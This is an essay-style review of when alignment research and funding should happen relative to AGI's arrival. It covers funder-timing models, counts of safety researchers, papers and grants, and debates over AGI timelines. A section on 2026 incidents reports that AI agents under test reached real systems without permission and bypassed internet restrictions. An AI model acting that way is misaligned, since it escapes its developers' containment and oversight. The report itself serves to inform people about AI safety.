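A commenter who had worked on similar problems found an error in the fire alarm calculation. The value of money after the alarm, compared with money before it, depends on whether the user counts in dollars, millions or billions. The cause is that the two periods have different exponents. Take research spending of $800 million a year. Measured in millions, it produces 800^0.3, or 7.4 units of research a year, at the ordinary exponent, and 800^0.05, or 1.4, during the alarm. Measured in billions, the same spending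 produces 0.94 and 0.99. A change of unit has turned an alarm that makes money far less productive into one that makes it slightly more productive. (The earlier calculations in the running example avoid this problem because they use the same exponent in every year.)

Cook replied that the error doesn't affect the main results, which assume no spending after an alarm. It does affect the 36% and 56% gains. He planned to keep one exponent throughout and multiply the returns during the alarm by a constant, which would remove the dependence on units. The commenter thought the approach was largely right for someone who could allocate the whole budget, but thought mistakes of this size made the numbers unreliable. If several funders respond to one another, the problem becomes a game, which is much harder to solve. Cook thought treating them as one big funder was a good enough approximation, because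 the main funders share a goal.

Another reader's instinct was that spending so much faster would be a terrible idea. Using the exponent η means assuming an endless supply of projects that get gradually worse. But funders may run out of projects that do any good, or gain a reputation for wasting money, and more spending could then do harm. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders lacked the staff to assess grants and had few projects that could absorb large sums. Seeding new projects could improve later returns, but their model keeps η the same every year.

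### Dickens's simpler model

Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should time their giving, had earlier built a model with six inputs. In the model, AGI arrives at an uncertain date and is friendly only if total spending on safety research has reached some unknown amount. Once a decade, the funder decides how much of its capital to spend. If AGI is unfriendly, everyone dies; otherwise, the funder gets utility equal to the logarithm of its remaining money.

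If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, falling to 1% or 2% if AGI still hasn't appeared. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that a nearer date calls for faster spending, but his rates are much lower. This is partly because his funder values the money left over after AGI, while theirs values only success. In an earlier version of his model, which gave leftover money no value, the funder spent far more each decade. Dickens assumed that money turns into research instantly at any scale, which removes the penalty for spending it all at once.

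When asked about labour, Dickens used different assumptions: the field had 1% of the capacity it needed, capacity-building returned 20% a year, and the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to do nothing but build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. He wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly. As in Cook and Corlouer's second model, rapid growth in capacity concentrates research very late, even without a shock. The plan fails badly if AGI comes before 2050.

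### From a funder's money to a company's computers

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a recent paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same timing question for a single AI company. The company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from when AI automates software engineering to when it outperforms the best experts at nearly all mental work, so the whole period falls within what Cotra calls crunch time.

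*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* takes its risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are judgements, and include a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed. In the paper's baseline, safety research should get more computing power relative to customers early on than it does later. Safety knowledge reduces every later danger by the same proportion, so early knowledge protects people for longer, while computing power that serves customers becomes more valuable as models improve. As long as neither use hits a limit, the ratio of safety's share to the customers' share should fall by at least 10% a month.

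The amount of safety work can fall more slowly than the ratio because the company's total computing power doubles every six months, or grows by about 12% a month. If the customers' share stayed constant and the ratio fell at the slowest permitted rate, the computing power going to safety would barely change.

Later work becomes preferable only if the productivity of safety research grows by more than 5.5% a month. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it would have to more than triple over the 18 months.

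A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), tests the considerations behind nearsightedness more directly. Gan supposes that a company can stop capability research for 12 months and give the freed computing power to safety, and asks when it should do so. If the results of safety research keep their value, the best time is the very start, whether productivity stays constant or triples by the end. If productivity stays constant but half the value of early knowledge fades over the period, the best start is month 2.1, with almost no gain over starting immediately. If productivity triples and half the value fades, the best start is month 9.2, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate start.

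Waiting helps Gan's company less than it helps Cook and Corlouer's funder, for two reasons. The company's computers don't earn interest, so a month of computing withheld from safety doesn't grow into more computing later. And in Gan's model a catastrophe can happen at any time during the 18 months, so the company needs safety knowledge before the danger it protects against arises. In Cook and Corlouer's model, only preparedness on the day AGI arrives counts.

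## Does a shock bring a surge of alignment research? The record so far

A funder who expects outsiders to bring a surge of alignment research has reason to spend before they arrive. In the about 25 years that people have worked on alignment, several events could have drawn outsiders in, including the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a series of security incidents in 2026. What happened looks quite different depending on whether it is measured in researchers, papers or money.

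### Researchers

The most detailed headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), counts about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety. Its author listed 70 organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The same author had counted about 300 people in 2022, which implies growth of 26% a year since then. The author's curve for the period since 2010 gives 21% a year.

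These numbers involve a lot of judgement. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 count, used a conservative estimate of 5 people for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence because many of the centre's 21 research fellows worked elsewhere. The 2025 list of policy and other non-technical organisations gives the centre 25. One reader noticed that the new version also raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than the latest one, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025.

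The early part of the curve is too high, because the author assumes that every organisation has always had its present size. For example, the author counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. The curve shows about 50 people in 2015, but a reader who was around then guessed that at most 30 were working on existential risk from AI, and the author agreed that 50 was too high. The same assumption hides any surge inside an existing organisation. If a shock had led Anthropic to double its alignment team in one year, the curve would show the larger team in every year since 2021.

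New organisations are easier to date. Those founded in 2020 have 20 people on the 2025 list, compared with 110 for those founded in 2021, 122 for 2022 and 136 for 2023. The sharp rise therefore came in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the numbers grew little after that. Of the 136 people for 2023, 50 work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain created it in a year of public alarm about AI, so ChatGPT may well have had an effect there, but there was no similar jump among the other organisations on the list.

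The number of people working on policy, governance and advocacy grew faster, from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, with growth picking up around 2023. MIRI appears on the technical list as an organisation that closed in 2024, and on the non-technical list as an advocacy group that started that year and has 5 staff.

Far more people work on making AI more capable than on making it safe. In 2023 there were plausibly 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide, more than 300 for each person in technical safety. A reader of the 2025 analysis thought the capabilities side was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If it grows by 35% a year and safety by 21%, the ratio will double in a little over six years. The gap is smaller inside the leading AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers five of them and puts safety teams at under 5% of staff in the company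 with the highest share and under 1% in the one with the lowest.

### Papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. A language model classified each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract. Work on fairness or ordinary reliability did not count as AI safety.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety papers compared with the year before |
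|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.9 times |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.1 times |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 3.7 times |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 2.0 times |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1.3 times |

This series does have a step in 2024. Researchers wrote most of that year's papers between the middle of 2023 and May 2024, so the step is consistent with a response to ChatGPT about a year after its release.

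Researchers may have been responding to new opportunities rather than out of alarm. ChatGPT and the downloadable models that followed gave them capable systems to study, and universities had new reasons to study them. The topics suggest that opportunity mattered a good deal. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability, 457 are about training methods for alignment, and several hundred more are about attacks on models and defences against them. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and 27 are about agent foundations, the theoretical work closest to what Soares considers serial. However, the count covers only conference papers, and theorists often publish on forums.

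Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations, and it happened without a terrible accident. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text was available (16%) had one. The method misses perhaps a tenth of such links, too few to change the result much.

If the end point came now, the conference series would also fit the 90% claim, since 2,113 of its 2,328 papers since 2019, or 91%, date from 2024 to 2026. Counting people instead, with growth of 21% a year, would put about 44% of the work in those three years. Neither figure shows how close the end point is. If the series continues for another decade, the papers from 2024 to 2026 may turn out to be a small early part of it.

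Older counts used broader definitions of safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory searched a database of 260 million scholarly articles and found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, as reported in DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). The researchers deliberately included topics beyond existential risk, such as bias, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The conference count uses a stricter definition and finds 1% or less for 2019 to 2022. The Observatory's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found that safety was still a small fraction of research in both the United States and China.

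### Money

Funding has risen more abruptly than headcount. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, about six times the 2024 amount.

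Other funders have grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares what the main funders gave in 2025 with what they were expected to give in 2026, as of 1 November. It counts funding for policy work, so its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the one above.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
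| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M |
| Sum | about $570M | about $1,850M |

Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defence against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of these grants. Even allowing generously for these problems, the total probably doubled or tripled in a year.

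A fund can also distribute more money without its original donor giving more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, organised $41 million in funding in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Nearly all of the 2026 increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined that year's round and gave $29 million. Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the earlier rounds, gave $34 million. Moskovitz and his wife are also the main donors behind Coefficient Giving.

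New AI research companies are still raising much larger sums. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites an estimate by *The Economist* that 29 of them raised $23 billion in about two years. If Manifund's funders give as much as they expect to, their total for 2025 and 2026 will be a tenth of that.

The number of papers jumped first, and funding followed about two years later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 dated events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, describes a similar pattern, in which money and research attention rarely rise together and one tends to follow the other by years. A trigger might therefore produce several smaller increases in effort, one for each kind of resource, spread over half a decade.

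### What counts as alignment research

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means training a model to give better outputs. Many are on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. Including all of these people could nearly double the headcount of 600. Spending estimates depend even more on what counts as alignment. Singh notes that Safe Superintelligence, a company that says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, has reportedly raised $8 billion. Counting that as alignment spending would add more than four times what all of Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

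In 2026 some alignment researchers argued that much of the field's work had also made AI more capable. For example, alignment researchers helped develop learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The series above counts all such work as alignment effort, but it may have brought the end point closer. In the running example, suppose the 15 early units of work had brought the end point a year closer and left the trigger where it was. The field would have lost 45 late units, three times the work it did in all the early years.

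A researcher who leads oversight work at Anthropic disagreed with the critics, arguing that science does badly when people restrict which questions others may ask. The main critic replied that he didn't want restrictions. He wanted more work driven by curiosity about surprising behaviour and less aimed at what works in the short term. Nobody in the exchange measured how much of the field's output had helped capabilities, so the size of the correction is unknown.

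Counts also leave out decisions not to publish or pursue an idea. One researcher recalled that in early 2023 his group in Prague had seen how to get much more out of language models by letting them write out their thoughts. The group wrote nothing about it and worked on theory instead. It got almost no credit and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, whereas the opposite choice might have made it larger and better known. If funders reward visible output, a surge of funding may expand the kind of alignment research that also speeds up AI.

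### How companies and governments responded to the 2026 incidents

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents being tested had reached real computer systems they had no permission to use. These incidents were a fairly good test of the trigger hypothesis because they were both accidents and documented failures, involved leading companies, and received a great deal of attention. But they were much milder than the "terrible" accident in the Alignment Forum argument, so a weak response to them doesn't rule out a strong response to something worse.

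Companies acted within weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After another incident on 20 September, it paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

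Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It described its response on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the measures were about containment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* lists sealed test environments without internet access by default, checks on that isolation before every evaluation, and fewer staff with standing access to the models. The response also included some alignment research, an experiment on how flawed training incentives can lead to broader misbehaviour.

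About 150 of Anthropic's product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, but not to alignment research. That number equals a quarter of the technical safety field as of 2025, and the move shows that a company can redirect people very quickly. But it is unclear whether the incidents caused it. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the August response, while eSecurity Planet dates it to an earlier companywide push on security.

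A pause doesn't increase alignment effort unless the company gives the idle computers or people to alignment research, as it does in Gan's model. It can still change the effort curve by delaying the end point. If OpenAI's first pause of two weeks delayed the end point by its full length, the field in the running example would gain about 0.04 units of work at the early rate, or 1.7 at the late rate.

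Governments mostly opened inquiries and made rules. Senator Josh Hawley began an investigation of OpenAI in September. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was also investigating several companies by then, but its inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incidents, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026). A new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, met in October. It commissioned a report on AI risk, including how well developers can control their models, and asked an official to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

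Political donations shifted too. Hashim and Irwin found that the largest campaign fund opposed to AI regulation had received no donations in the latest quarter, while funds backing safety rules had become a major force. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that one of these funds won all six races it spent on in November. The newsletter notes that the cause is uncertain, since voters had many other concerns and much of the anger was about data centres. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects even the new Congress to find a strong AI law hard to pass because the president can veto it. Such a law might eventually require companies to do more alignment research, but so far there has been no vote to fund any.

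The clearest example of new public funding after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came from Britain, which announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute on 24 October. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presents those incidents as background to the announcement. But two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in a common programming language, and that was probably a more immediate worry.

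The institute's £120 million is a fifth of a package of about £600 million. According to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*, another £165 million is for a biosecurity laboratory and tools against pathogens, £130 million is for cyber defence, and most of the remainder is for industry and research unconnected with safety. The institute funds alignment research through its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and had £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The project predates the incidents, and the announced breakdown doesn't show how much of the new £120 million will go to it.

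### Whether alignment funding rose because of the incidents

The largest alignment grant of the year came too early to be a response to the incidents. The nonprofit Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving for what it calls rigorous alignment research. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July, before the incidents became public. The two organisations had first discussed the grant at least six weeks earlier.

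Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the time was right because philanthropic funding has grown and AI systems can now make progress on theory. It doesn't cite an accident. About a third of the grant, $52 million, depends partly on whether Resolution can hire enough people.

The timing of grants in August is better evidence of a response. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety that month, slightly more than in all of 2025. This could have been a reaction to the July incidents, since its staff can now act quickly enough. They approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

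But Coefficient attributes its urgency to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, the revenue of AI companies and its own staff's daily use of AI. It also expects many new donors and wants to prepare organisations to use their money well. It had been changing how it worked for 18 months, and had run a project in the spring to speed up its decisions. It mentions the incidents only once, when discussing Redwood Research, which received more than $70 million over two years. There, it praises Redwood's earlier research and then notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood helped investigate one of the incidents. Redwood had 10 people in the 2025 headcount, so most of the money will have to go on new staff and computing.

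Coefficient's giving to global health rose at the same time, which counts against any explanation specific to AI accidents. On 23 July it announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, a charity that mostly funds global health, instead of the $175 million it had planned for 2026. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) infers that wealth from AI explains the gift, though the announcement doesn't say so. Richer donors would explain why giving to both causes rose.

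Much of the other growth in Manifund's table had also begun before July. Applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round closed on 22 April, and the OpenAI Foundation described its planned grants in June. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect one another for risks such as models escaping from test environments. The prize looks more like a response to the incidents, but it is for work on security rather than alignment.

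Evidence on hiring is thinner. *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic was recruiting 32 specialists to stop people from using its models for weapons, cybercrime and fraud. The entry dates from 16 July, before Anthropic disclosed any incidents of its own.

Four months is also too short to judge whether the incidents led to more alignment researchers or papers. Papers for NeurIPS 2026 were due in May, so none of them could be a response to the incidents. A machine-learning researcher who decided in August to change fields might publish in 2027, and a newcomer would need several years of training. Money and security staff can move within weeks, which partly explains why they dominate the record so far.

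### Pandemic preparedness after COVID-19

A commenter on the Alignment Forum argument raised COVID-19 as a counterexample, asking whether such a huge and obvious biological disaster had led to large amounts of money and competence going into preventing the next pandemic. People who expect a surge in alignment research also cite the pandemic, as evidence for their view, because the United States went from dismissing the virus to lockdown within a few weeks in early 2020.

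Money to fight COVID-19 came quickly, but money to prevent later pandemics came slowly and in much smaller amounts. The American vaccine programme alone had more than $10 billion within months. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress did not fund the plan. In 2023 the US government put $5 billion into better vaccines and treatments for coronaviruses, mostly from unspent emergency money. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that poorer countries needed about $10 billion a year in extra international help to prepare for pandemics. The fund created for this purpose raised about $2 billion in total in its first years.

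Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants show the delay at one funder. They totaled $30 million in 2024, four years after the pandemic began, then $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. The rise coincides with growth in its AI funding and the expected arrival of new donors. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory is also part of a package on AI.

The anthrax letters of 2001 were a much smaller disaster but had a larger effect on research. They killed five people in the United States, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The National Institutes of Health increased its annual spending on biodefence research from tens of millions of dollars to more than a billion by 2003, and kept it at roughly that level for over a decade. An increase that large within two years is close to what the trigger must produce in the running example. The letters were an attack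 by an unknown enemy in a country preparing for war, and an existing agency had scientists and laboratories ready to fund. COVID-19, by contrast, produced exhaustion and political division, and many voters wanted to stop thinking about it.

These two cases suggest that the number of victims does not reliably predict how much research follows an accident. The amount of research depends heavily on whom people blame and on whether an agency exists that can spend the money. The response to the AI incidents of 2026 has so far resembled the response to COVID-19, with most of the immediate effort going to containing the problem.

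### Which trigger has the best support

AI's economic weight has the best support of the three triggers proposed in the Alignment Forum argument, although in a weaker form, since AI is nowhere near a majority of GDP. The 2026 funding increase followed growth in AI companies' revenue, which the largest funder cites as one of its reasons. Several of the expected new donors would get their money directly from AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Resolution expects a lot of giving after Anthropic's planned IPO.

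Much of the new money in 2026 came from people who had been worried for years and who became richer or decided that the danger was nearer. In the argument, by contrast, people who had ignored alignment start to work on it because AI has become so important to the economy. The funding also depends on the value of AI companies, so a crash in their shares could end the surge while the technology kept improving.

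The record gives some support to the idea that documented failures bring more alignment research. The step in conference papers shows that researchers will move when they have capable systems to study, and some of their work is on those systems' faults. But few conference papers are about partial deception, the failure the argument names. Researchers had published demonstrations of deceptive behaviour in language models by the end of 2024, yet scheming and deception make up only about 1.5% of the safety papers since 2019. Some people persuaded by those demonstrations may have gone into interpretability instead, and that share doesn't include their papers.

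Of the possible triggers for alignment research specifically, accidents have the weakest evidence. They led to pauses, inquiries, security measures and money for a testing institute, and they may have sped up a few grants that were already likely. The argument is about a much worse accident, and only an accident of that kind would test it.

A surge that depends on wealth could be very large. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and cites an estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions into AI safety and governance within several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The running example's 45-fold growth from Coefficient's 2024 level would bring funding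 to about $7.6 billion a year, which the hoped-for tens of billions could support.

Giving away $7.6 billion a year would require enough grantmakers to decide where it goes. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. At those rates, the work would take between 76 and 250 grantmakers. Coefficient had 43 people on its AI grant teams in November, and it says staff time is the main thing limiting its growth.

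## Planning for the final years without knowing when they are

Drawing the effort curve means counting back from the end point, which requires knowing its date. People can follow a rule such as "do most of the work in the final three years" only if they can recognise the start of those years when it comes. The rise in funding in 2026 doesn't show how close the end point is, and a rise in headcount or papers wouldn't either.

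Suppose a funder in the running example has saved enough for the 135 late units and expects the end point at the end of year 18. The funder starts spending 45 units a year at the end of year 15. If the end point comes two years early, the funder has spent only 45 units and the other 90 are useless. If it comes seven years late, the money runs out in year 18, and the field goes back to 1 unit a year when its work is supposed to be most valuable.

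### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that there will never be a moment when people recognize that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment by psychologists Latané and Darley, in which a room slowly filled with smoke. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. People judge whether to worry by looking at each other's faces, which all appear calm.

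Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when the alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish. He expects plenty of evidence that advanced AI is near, but no shared signal that would let people act on it without that risk.

One of his reasons is that even inventors often fail to predict their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the leading project know even less. Successes are also ambiguous, because a computer that wins at chess may show that AI has advanced or that chess was easier than people thought.

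A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Research is probably more predictable, since computing power accumulates and people can measure trends in what AI can do. But if AGI still needs an unknown number of new ideas, those trends only partly predict when it will arrive.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people who confidently predict distant AGI have thought much about it. He once asked a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people gave tentative answers. One predicted that no system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best results had been 50% to 60%. Within months a system reached about 70%, which didn't refute the prediction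 but closed much of the gap.

His survey evidence is weaker. AI researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked about every task gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Readers pointed out that the first group had just given dates for several individual occupations, and may have put "all occupations" later to stay consistent with those answers.

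Anyone who waited until everyone agreed that AGI was near and knew what to do about it would be joining a field that was no longer neglected, with 45 units instead of 1. Yudkowsky therefore advises people who intend to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they can, and to publish it. He had noticed that donors who said they would give "next year" often said the same thing a year later.

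These points rule out timing the work by waiting for general agreement, but they don't show that early research is productive. Someone could accept them all and still spend the early years on recruitment and savings. One commenter pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, and suggested a partial remedy on that model. If laboratories or funders agreed in advance to act when AI reached some fairly arbitrary level, and practised doing so, they wouldn't need to agree about the date.

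### The public warnings of 2026

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which signals that AI is close to general human ability, from a warning shot, in which an AI does damage or misbehaves. The security incidents from July to September were warning shots. They gave companies reasons to pause, but they are poor evidence about whether AGI is two years away or ten.

The signs of capability were also strong. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it could be two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The change came amid a run of scientific results, including one in which a mathematician at Anthropic, working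 with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. An outside specialist's technical checks had found no fault in the proof by 27 November, though the institute offering a prize for it has not yet recognised it.

Yudkowsky got some of the details wrong. He expected heads of major research groups to keep ridiculing such fears almost until the end, and thought it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived. Leading figures now talk publicly about AGI arriving in two or three years. Either the end is close, as his reasoning would imply, or people became willing to say such things sooner than he expected.

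His main claim has held up better, because the warnings have not produced agreement. Hassabis admits that he uses urgent language partly to get governments' and economists' attention, which gives sceptics a reason to discount it. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he also thinks "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better. People who accept his timeline may still disagree about what to do.

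The wider public seems to have reacted least. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls public awareness of AI its forecasters' biggest predictive error, since the survey they track shows no increase. One reader thought most people had either not heard of the summer's incidents or dismissed them as hype, while governments and staff at AI companies took them seriously. That may be enough for alignment research, which depends mainly on companies, funders and researchers. Some of them have acted on the warning signs while still disagreeing about the danger.

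### Ord's case for broad timelines

If no alarm is coming, people have to plan with a range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives his range for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord thinks everyone should have a range of roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and a narrow range implies that nearly all who disagree with it are wrong. Many of them are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, is known for expecting AGI soon. His median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030 when Ord wrote, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord converts Kokotajlo's forecast into a 28% chance that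 such AI arrives in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later, so a planner who picked the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

Ord warns governments against using this uncertainty as a reason to choose whichever date suits them or to wait until the date becomes clear. Like Yudkowsky, he expects the uncertainty to last until there is time only for hurried measures.

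He also thinks people give up too easily on slow projects. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he assumed there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for readers. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

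Ord's other examples include founding organisations, doing foundational research, completing a PhD and training students. Ten years ago the researcher Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to start, and hundreds of people now work in it. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

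A late date also changes which plans are useful. By 2035, different companies might lead AI, its core technology might have changed, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. Work designed around today's companies and officials would then lose value, and ideas that seem politically impossible now might become feasible. Ord, like Hanson, worries that people who name an early year will lose credibility if nothing happens that year.

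Ord therefore recommends a portfolio. He thinks governments should prepare more for early arrival, but people who already work on AI risk may be betting too heavily on it. He isn't certain, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. In the August interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) summarises Ord's view that individuals can specialise as long as somebody covers each plausible period. Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose up to half its expected value, but thinks it could easily make up for this if it had 10 or 100 times the impact.

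### Greenblatt's case for early dates

Ryan Greenblatt agreed that people should keep a wide range of dates in mind and plan for all of them. But in a reply to the essay, he said that most of the available labour, weighted by quality, should focus on the early dates.

He puts the probability of fully automating AI research at about 25% within 2.5 years and 50% within 5. If he took other experts' views into account, his range would be a bit wider and his median later, but he would also give very early dates a higher probability, so this changes little for planning. He thinks the arguments for his estimates are good, but concedes that they aren't clear-cut and that experts haven't reached consensus.

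His main claim is that an hour of work achieves more if AI arrives soon. Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, as Ord also says, and it is easier to design something for a world that closely resembles today's. He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous and that most kinds of work make more difference when the danger is greater, though this depends on which kinds of work matter most. He thinks people reason better about a near, concrete situation than about a remote one.

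Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful, and rarely does much harm, if the date turns out to be late. Work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early. A method for monitoring today's AI agents could lead to methods for later ones, whereas a half-finished PhD might help very little in 2028. His argument is weakest where nearsightedness and changes in technology could make early work obsolete, as they could with the monitoring method.

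The objection he took most seriously concerned "better futures" work, which aims to make the future go well in ways other than preventing catastrophe. If much of the field's work should be of this kind, and if it achieves more when there is a long time left, then people should give late dates more attention. He was inclined to reject both premises but was very uncertain about them.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, likewise, a funder who expects AGI soon should usually not save money in case it arrives late. But the model doesn't include the benefits Ord expects from founding fields and institutions.

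Another commenter disputed Ord's claim that people in the field already hedge strongly against early dates, arguing that they work too much on solving alignment and too little on delaying AI. They are less likely to solve alignment if AI comes early, so the case for delay is strongest in the situation they are supposed to be hedging against. The commenter also complained that research reports on other problems with advanced AI almost never discuss how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. The commenter acknowledged that delay might be impractical, but argued that it would help with all of these problems if it worked.

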